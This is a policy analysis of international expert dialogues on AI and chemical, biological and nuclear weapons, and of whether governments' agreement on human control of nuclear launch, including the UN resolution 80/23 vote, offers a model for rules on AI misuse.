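INHR and CNAS, a Washington think tank, bring together a wider range of countries. Their dialogue includes retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from China, Russia, India, the United States and nine other countries. Its main subject is military AI, but its biology working group met in Thailand and the United States, and later alongside AI and BWC meetings in Geneva and Shanghai.

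In December 2025 INHR brought the group's 20 recommendations to the BWC. They cover training, tests of AI models, national policy and international cooperation. Many ask governments only to "consider" or "explore" something, but a few are quite specific:

- Investors should provide biosecurity training to AI start-ups as a condition of funding them.
- Evaluators should test models together with the robots and other tools that people would use with them.
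- Evaluators should not confirm a danger in the laboratory if this could mean creating a dangerous organism.
- Governments should consider compulsory rules where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily.
- Governments should consider whether to restrict access to the weights of some models trained on sensitive biological data.

Fourteen organisations endorsed the list, including Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Service Institution of India and Johns Hopkins University's health security centre. Their endorsements are useful evidence that institutions in China, Russia, India and the United States can accept a sentence about compulsory rules for companies. However, no government or frontier AI developer endorsed the list. The participants took part as individuals, and some may disagree with parts of the text. CNAS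 helped draft it but never endorses such documents.

The recommendations have had no visible effect on the BWC negotiations. One asks governments to consider a mechanism for scientific advice on AI and other new technologies, but the members had been negotiating over such a mechanism since 2023. The December meeting dealt only with procedure, and Guthrie's reports on the next working group session record no debate on AI. Delegates may have read the recommendations and used them in private.

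### A rehearsal in Trieste

In the 2024 exercise in Trieste, governments mostly influenced the dialogue rather than the other way round. BWC members were already considering a "hybrid" system of scientific advice, in which a meeting open to experts from every member state would discuss a topic before a smaller group of experts studied it. UNIDIR had examined the options in 2021. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes how the academies rehearsed both stages, with an online meeting in November 2023 and the smaller one in Trieste three months later.

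The participants suggested a primer on AI for BWC members and a temporary working group to study AI tools that design proteins. They also warned that worry about AI might distract governments from older, more likely biological threats. But they did not try to make recommendations, so governments had no proposal to adopt.

The science mechanism that delegates were discussing in 2026 has the same basic design as the Trieste rehearsal, but would probably look much the same if the rehearsal had never happened. The rehearsal does give the mechanism's supporters an example to show anyone who doubts that the design could work. Its officers came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland, the United States, Iran and Argentina, and the participants accepted a common report on AI after two days. They were scientists speaking for themselves under a rule that nobody would be quoted by name, so agreement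 was easier for them than it would be for official delegates.

NTI wants a more permanent arrangement. According to NTI's *AI & Tech*, its AIxBio Global Forum works to help international governance reduce biological risks from AI. The workshop it held with RAND in Paris in February 2025 had no visible effect on the AI summit there that month, whose statement did not mention weapons.

### Berlin, Rabat and the OPCW

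When a government or a treaty body organises the meeting, ideas have less far to travel. In their statement to the CWC's members, Kiyaei and Roul name the Berlin and Rabat conferences among the events that laid a foundation for the OPCW's work on AI. The dates allow a rough check of what each could have contributed:

1. In April 2024 the OPCW's Director-General met outside experts, including people from Google DeepMind.
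2. In June the German foreign ministry held the Berlin conference.
3. In July the Director-General announced the temporary working group on AI.
4. In October the OPCW and Morocco held the Rabat conference.
5. In January 2025 the working group's mandate began.

Rabat can't have prompted the working group, though it may have influenced what the OPCW asked the group to study. Berlin and the smaller meeting in April both came early enough to have prompted it. The April meeting looks like the more likely influence, because an employee of Google DeepMind later joined the working group and the person who could create the group attended that meeting.

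The Rabat conference was useful in a different way because it involved just under a quarter of the CWC's members, far more countries than any AI company or safety institute normally talks to about chemical weapons. Kiyaei and Roul wanted members to draw on both conferences to develop international norms for AI in the chemical industry. Members had not done so by March 2026, when the working group published its report.

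### The Asilomar principles

In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned much of their agreement into rules for the research it funded. Few expert meetings have had such a direct effect, and this one did because a single agency controlled much of the field's funding.

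CNS, an American research centre on weapons proliferation, held its April 2026 conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons at the same site. Participants came from AI companies, several foreign ministries, universities and American national laboratories (CNS, 2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, gave the keynote.

Two months later the organisers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under these principles, AI must protect human survival, leave decisions on nuclear use to people, strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability, and not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. They also require that monitoring with AI be responsible, that governance include the whole world, and that developers help to anticipate risks.

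Few governments would object to most of this. The principle on developers is the most demanding. Under it, companies should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase, and their legal and financial obligations should reflect the need to prevent human extinction. But it sets no threshold and doesn't specify who would check compliance. The conference secretariat adopted the principles based on the discussions, so the companies that sent people have not committed to anything.

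*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Developers now make most of these decisions themselves. The conference launched an "Asilomar Process" to develop practical safeguards. Unlike the biologists of 1975, its organisers have no obvious agency that could turn the results into rules.

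### Who is in the room

Critics of these forums complain, with some justification, that the same people keep turning up. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton in the last two. Filippa Lentzos, who presented the civil society statement on biological weapons to the First Committee, spoke at Asilomar. Tianjin University's biosafety centre endorsed INHR's recommendations, and its director was on two organisations' lists for BWC meetings.

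The organisers partly intend this overlap in participants. Brookings describes its dialogue as having "consistent teams", and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years as a participant to argue for sustained dialogue. This is a good defence of the overlap when the aim is trust between two rival countries, but a weaker one when a forum claims to show expert consensus, since five statements from overlapping groups are not five independent opinions.

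AI developers stay away from these dialogues less than they used to. The conference programme in CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026) includes speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though none from Anthropic or an AI safety institute. OpenAI's speaker, Richard Johnson, is a former deputy assistant secretary of defence. His background must have made the conversation easier, but it also means that the weapons experts were partly talking to someone from their own field. The conference had no session on chemical weapons, the area where evidence on AI is most lacking.

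Participation by poorer and non-Western countries varies widely between meetings. It was strong at Trieste and Rabat. At Asilomar, the three speakers in the session on "international perspectives" covered South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia, but all worked at American institutions. No speaker on the programme came from an institution in China, Russia, India, Africa or Latin America. The organisers' principle that governance must be "globally inclusive" is a fair answer to this criticism only if later meetings include more people from these countries and regions.

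Adding seats might also change what the meetings conclude. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank help with building skills and capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Experts who agree about safety may therefore be further from most governments' priorities than their joint statements suggest.

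The last complaint is that the results are too general to use. Berke and colleagues reply that their principles are a first statement, meant to set an agenda and open to revision. That is reasonable two months after a conference, but would be much less so after several years. The US–China experts have been more specific, probably because they have met for longer and have to satisfy only two governments. More specific proposals attract other objections. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

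Some campaigners have given up on quiet persuasion. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and asked the public to mobilise against the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons. Public pressure can make a government want an agreement, but someone still has to work out its terms.

Experts with a workable text also need an official to give it to. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI as well as for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. The United States has no equivalent, and AsiaOne lists the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon among the bodies that share responsibility for these issues. An American participant with a proposal on AI and biological weapons will therefore find it harder than a Chinese participant to identify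 the right official.

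## Does agreement on human control of nuclear launch show a way?

The best-known idea these dialogues can claim is that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, diplomats have repeated it at the UN, and the Asilomar principles include it. Some people see it as the first rule about AI that both arms-control diplomats and AI specialists accept, and hope governments can reach a similar agreement on chemical and biological misuse.

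Governments do agree on human control of nuclear launch, but less than they appear to. They mean different things by human control, and in December 2025 six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a UN resolution that demanded it.

### Where AI could enter the nuclear chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also help armed forces plan and manage their weapons, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS uses "AI" to mean systems trained on large amounts of data, rather than older software that follows rules people wrote. Armed forces have used the older software for decades.

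AI could play a part at five points between when satellite sensors detect a possible missile launch and a nuclear response.

The first is the warning. A model could sort the sensor data and judge whether the heat came from a missile, a space rocket or a fire. Human control might then mean that an officer checks the alert against radar before passing it on. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Better software might have spared him the decision, and *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, lists fewer false alarms among the possible benefits of AI. But RSIS points out that little data exists to train or test such a model, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the model's training data so that it missed a particular threat.

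The next step is analysis, in which a model combines the alert with intelligence on troop movements and intercepted messages. Information now passes from a sensor to a weapon through a series of people, each of whom can object that something looks wrong. A US commission on AI predicted in 2021 that software would take over some of the intermediate stages. A president who reads only a machine's summary still makes the decision, but may have no way of noticing what the summary left out.

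A model could also give advice, for example by comparing possible responses. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to the Nobel laureates' meeting in Italy that July, Daryl Kimball warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decisions based on them. Planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis, so if a model had helped choose the targets, the leader would be choosing among options that no person had fully thought through. Officers under pressure may also trust a model's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's opinion.

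The last two points are communication and launch. Software could route an order around damaged links. Human control then means that the crews receive the order the leader gave and that the leader can still cancel it. At launch, human control means that no machine can start an attack by itself.

Hardly anyone defends letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. The harder arguments are about warning, analysis and advice, where military interest in AI is strongest. ORF reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, who found discussion of AI for early warning, for supporting commanders' decisions and for targeting in American, Chinese and Russian sources. Some Chinese experts also worried about trusting it too much. In March 2026, according to Kimball, the head of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because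 they help it interpret large streams of data. The command has other duties too, so the remark doesn't show that a model already helps to judge whether the country is under nuclear attack.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France put their commitment to human control of nuclear launch in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the NPT. Biden and Xi made theirs on 16 November 2024. The UN General Assembly quoted both commitments and added its own demand in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons issued a similar call a year later.

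| Text | Date | What people should control | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French working paper | July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | The three governments |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
| Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
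| Nuclear ban treaty declaration | December 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Members of the treaty, none of them nuclear-armed |

The Biden–Xi wording is the narrowest. A government could automate its warning, analysis and advice and still keep the promise, as long as a person gave the order. The 2022 wording also covers actions that inform the decision, though each government can judge which actions are "critical". The resolution covers the whole system.

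A separate series of summits on military AI, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), came closest to addressing human control of nuclear weapons and the misuse of AI together. REAIM met in Seoul in September 2024, four months after the AI safety summit there. According to press reports, the meeting's text called for human involvement in decisions on nuclear use and for preventing AI from helping states or terrorists spread weapons of mass destruction. About sixty countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China.

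Support shrank at the next REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text covered military AI in general, so a refusal to sign it is weak evidence of a country's position on nuclear launch. But the only series of summits that had taken up both subjects now lacks the support of the two governments whose developers matter most.

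The NPT's 2026 review conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The conference was an obvious chance to take the subject further, since all five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty and three of them had made their promise at the previous conference.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning could increase risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 75 member states, 26 that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The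 declaration is good evidence of what many other countries want, but it can't bind governments that have never joined the treaty.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico introduced the draft resolution in October 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025) lists the other original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the nuclear ban treaty.

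In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states that had not done so to publish policies confirming that these systems would never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry them out. Its reasons were that AI could shorten the time for a decision and produce "hallucinations", false outputs that look plausible, which might lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch.

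Klare reported that the First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No state with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution, even though it quoted with approval public promises made by four of them.

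France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said the three countries could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They restated their 2022 commitment to human control in the same words.

The complaint has some basis. The sponsors mentioned benefits only for checking and advancing disarmament, not for early warning. A few days earlier, the United States had argued that AI would give commanders a better picture of events and so reduce unintended harm. But the complaint can't explain the whole vote, because governments that shared it voted differently. Australia wanted more balance and voted yes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted yes, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan had a similar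 concern and abstained.

Russia's reasons were broader. Its delegate said nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, the balance that keeps each side from striking first. He also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He has a point about the definitions. Switzerland, which supported the text, told the committee that it did not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field, according to the United Nations transcript. RSIS also lists the meaning of control and of oversight among the questions that governments still have to answer, but the lack of agreed definitions is a better reason to start talks than to refuse them.

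The states that abstained were closer to the sponsors than their votes suggest. India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but it thought AI might improve NC3 and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the draft left out other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons and overlooked differences in what nuclear-armed states disclose. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

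### Why promise it and vote against it?

A government can believe in human control and still not want the General Assembly to define it. The American, British and French promise concerns "sovereign decisions", and those three governments decide what it requires. The resolution would give other countries a standard by which to judge them. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against being expected to meet it, even though the resolution has no legal force. This fits Russia's explanation well, and it fits the joint explanation better than the complaint about benefits does.

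The difference in scope probably mattered too. A promise about critical actions leaves room to automate routine parts of warning and communication, while a promise of "control and oversight" of the entire system might not, depending on who interprets it. This is a guess, since the three governments did not raise the objection, but their lawyers almost certainly noticed the change of wording.

The sponsors also tied the demand closely to disarmament, using the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in a two-page text. A country that rejects the ban treaty might dislike that link, although the resolution does not mention the treaty, and the countries that gave the joint explanation objected to such references only in other drafts. France and Britain neither opposed nor abstained on the separate military AI resolution, so they had no general objection to discussing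 military AI at the UN.

Mexico's delegate responded by telling the committee that the draft created no new process, cost nothing and reflected proposals from consultations that had begun in July. But Mexico also urged governments to "avoid a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, arguing that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*. This position was consistent with Mexico's goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, but it gave the Western nuclear powers an easy reason to vote against the draft.

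Other supporters thought Mexico had already conceded too much. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. Zimbabwe (2025) insisted that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. These governments see human control as a stopgap until the weapons are gone, while nuclear-armed states can treat it as a way to keep the weapons safely. Both sides can sign a sentence about human control as long as they don't have to state its purpose.

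None of this shows that the nuclear-armed states are about to hand launch decisions to software. The joint explanation is evidence of the opposite, because the Trump administration joined two allies in giving it. That administration had reversed the American vote on military AI, but it kept a nuclear promise made under Biden. ORF also sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the near future. The risk lies more in gradual change, as each country adds AI to warning and analysis to keep up with its rivals. ORF advises India to upgrade its systems in response to what other nuclear powers are doing.

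Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said on 3 November that his country was promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). Mexico could test whether the Western powers object to the wording or to the Assembly's involvement by offering them a paragraph on safer early warning and seeing whether any of them changes its vote.

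### From launch orders to chatbots

Velasco spoke of all weapons of mass destruction, but governments can't simply extend the nuclear rule to chemical and biological ones. It makes sense to ask who gives the order to use nuclear weapons, but a chemical attack would be illegal even if a president had personally approved it.

Requiring human control would not stop misuse by private groups either, because a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a virus already controls the decision. Such a rule also does not help in designing the tests and filters that might stop that person.

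The way governments reached the nuclear promise may be more useful than the promise itself. Two presidents agreed on one short sentence without defining its terms, and a year later diplomats could quote it in a UN resolution. The United States and China could agree on a similar sentence about misuse. For example, each could promise that developers on its territory will not release a model that would substantially help private groups make chemical or biological weapons. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 have already drafted something close to this, and the two governments now have an AI dialogue where they could discuss it. Because "substantially" would be as vague as "human control", the governments could sign the promise more easily but would have more trouble applying it.

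Governments could also be asked to publish what they require of AI developers, and might resist this less than a request to explain how they keep people in charge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That explanation may reveal something to an enemy, while the requirements for AI developers are mostly laws, many of which are already public.

The biggest difference between nuclear launch and AI is who has to keep the promise. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each owns its launch systems and commands the people who run them, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models. A presidential statement would change nothing at those companies until a regulator or legislature acted on it, and would have little effect on a model whose weights were already public.

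Governments also have a stronger reason of their own to keep a promise of human control over nuclear launch than a promise to prevent AI misuse, because none of them gains from an accidental launch. A developer and its home country get most of the benefit of releasing a model early, but an epidemic caused by its misuse could start anywhere and spread worldwide. The United States might reasonably trust China not to let a machine launch its missiles and still want proof that Chinese developers test their models properly.

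The nuclear agreement offers no method for getting such proof, because it has no verification. ORF notes that it is hard for outsiders to establish how much a nuclear command system uses AI. No country is likely to open that system to inspectors, and even if one did, the inspectors could not be sure that the software would be the same the next day. Civilian models are easier to check once they are released, because anyone can question a public chatbot and an AI institute can run the same tests on American and Chinese models. The institute would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

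A promise on misuse would also take more work to maintain. "A person gives the order" will mean the same thing with the next generation of AI, but testers have to judge again at every release whether a model gives substantial help with a weapon, and developers already find that difficult.

Supporters of a text on misuse could also learn from the order of events on nuclear launch. A few powerful governments made promises first, then resisted when the Assembly turned those promises into a demand. Nearly every state has already accepted the general ban on chemical and biological weapons, but the two governments with leading AI developers have not made a promise about AI. It would make sense to get that promise first, and then ask the Assembly to welcome it in language that presents it as the governments' own. Each government could make the promise more concrete by naming an agency to check its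 developers' tests.
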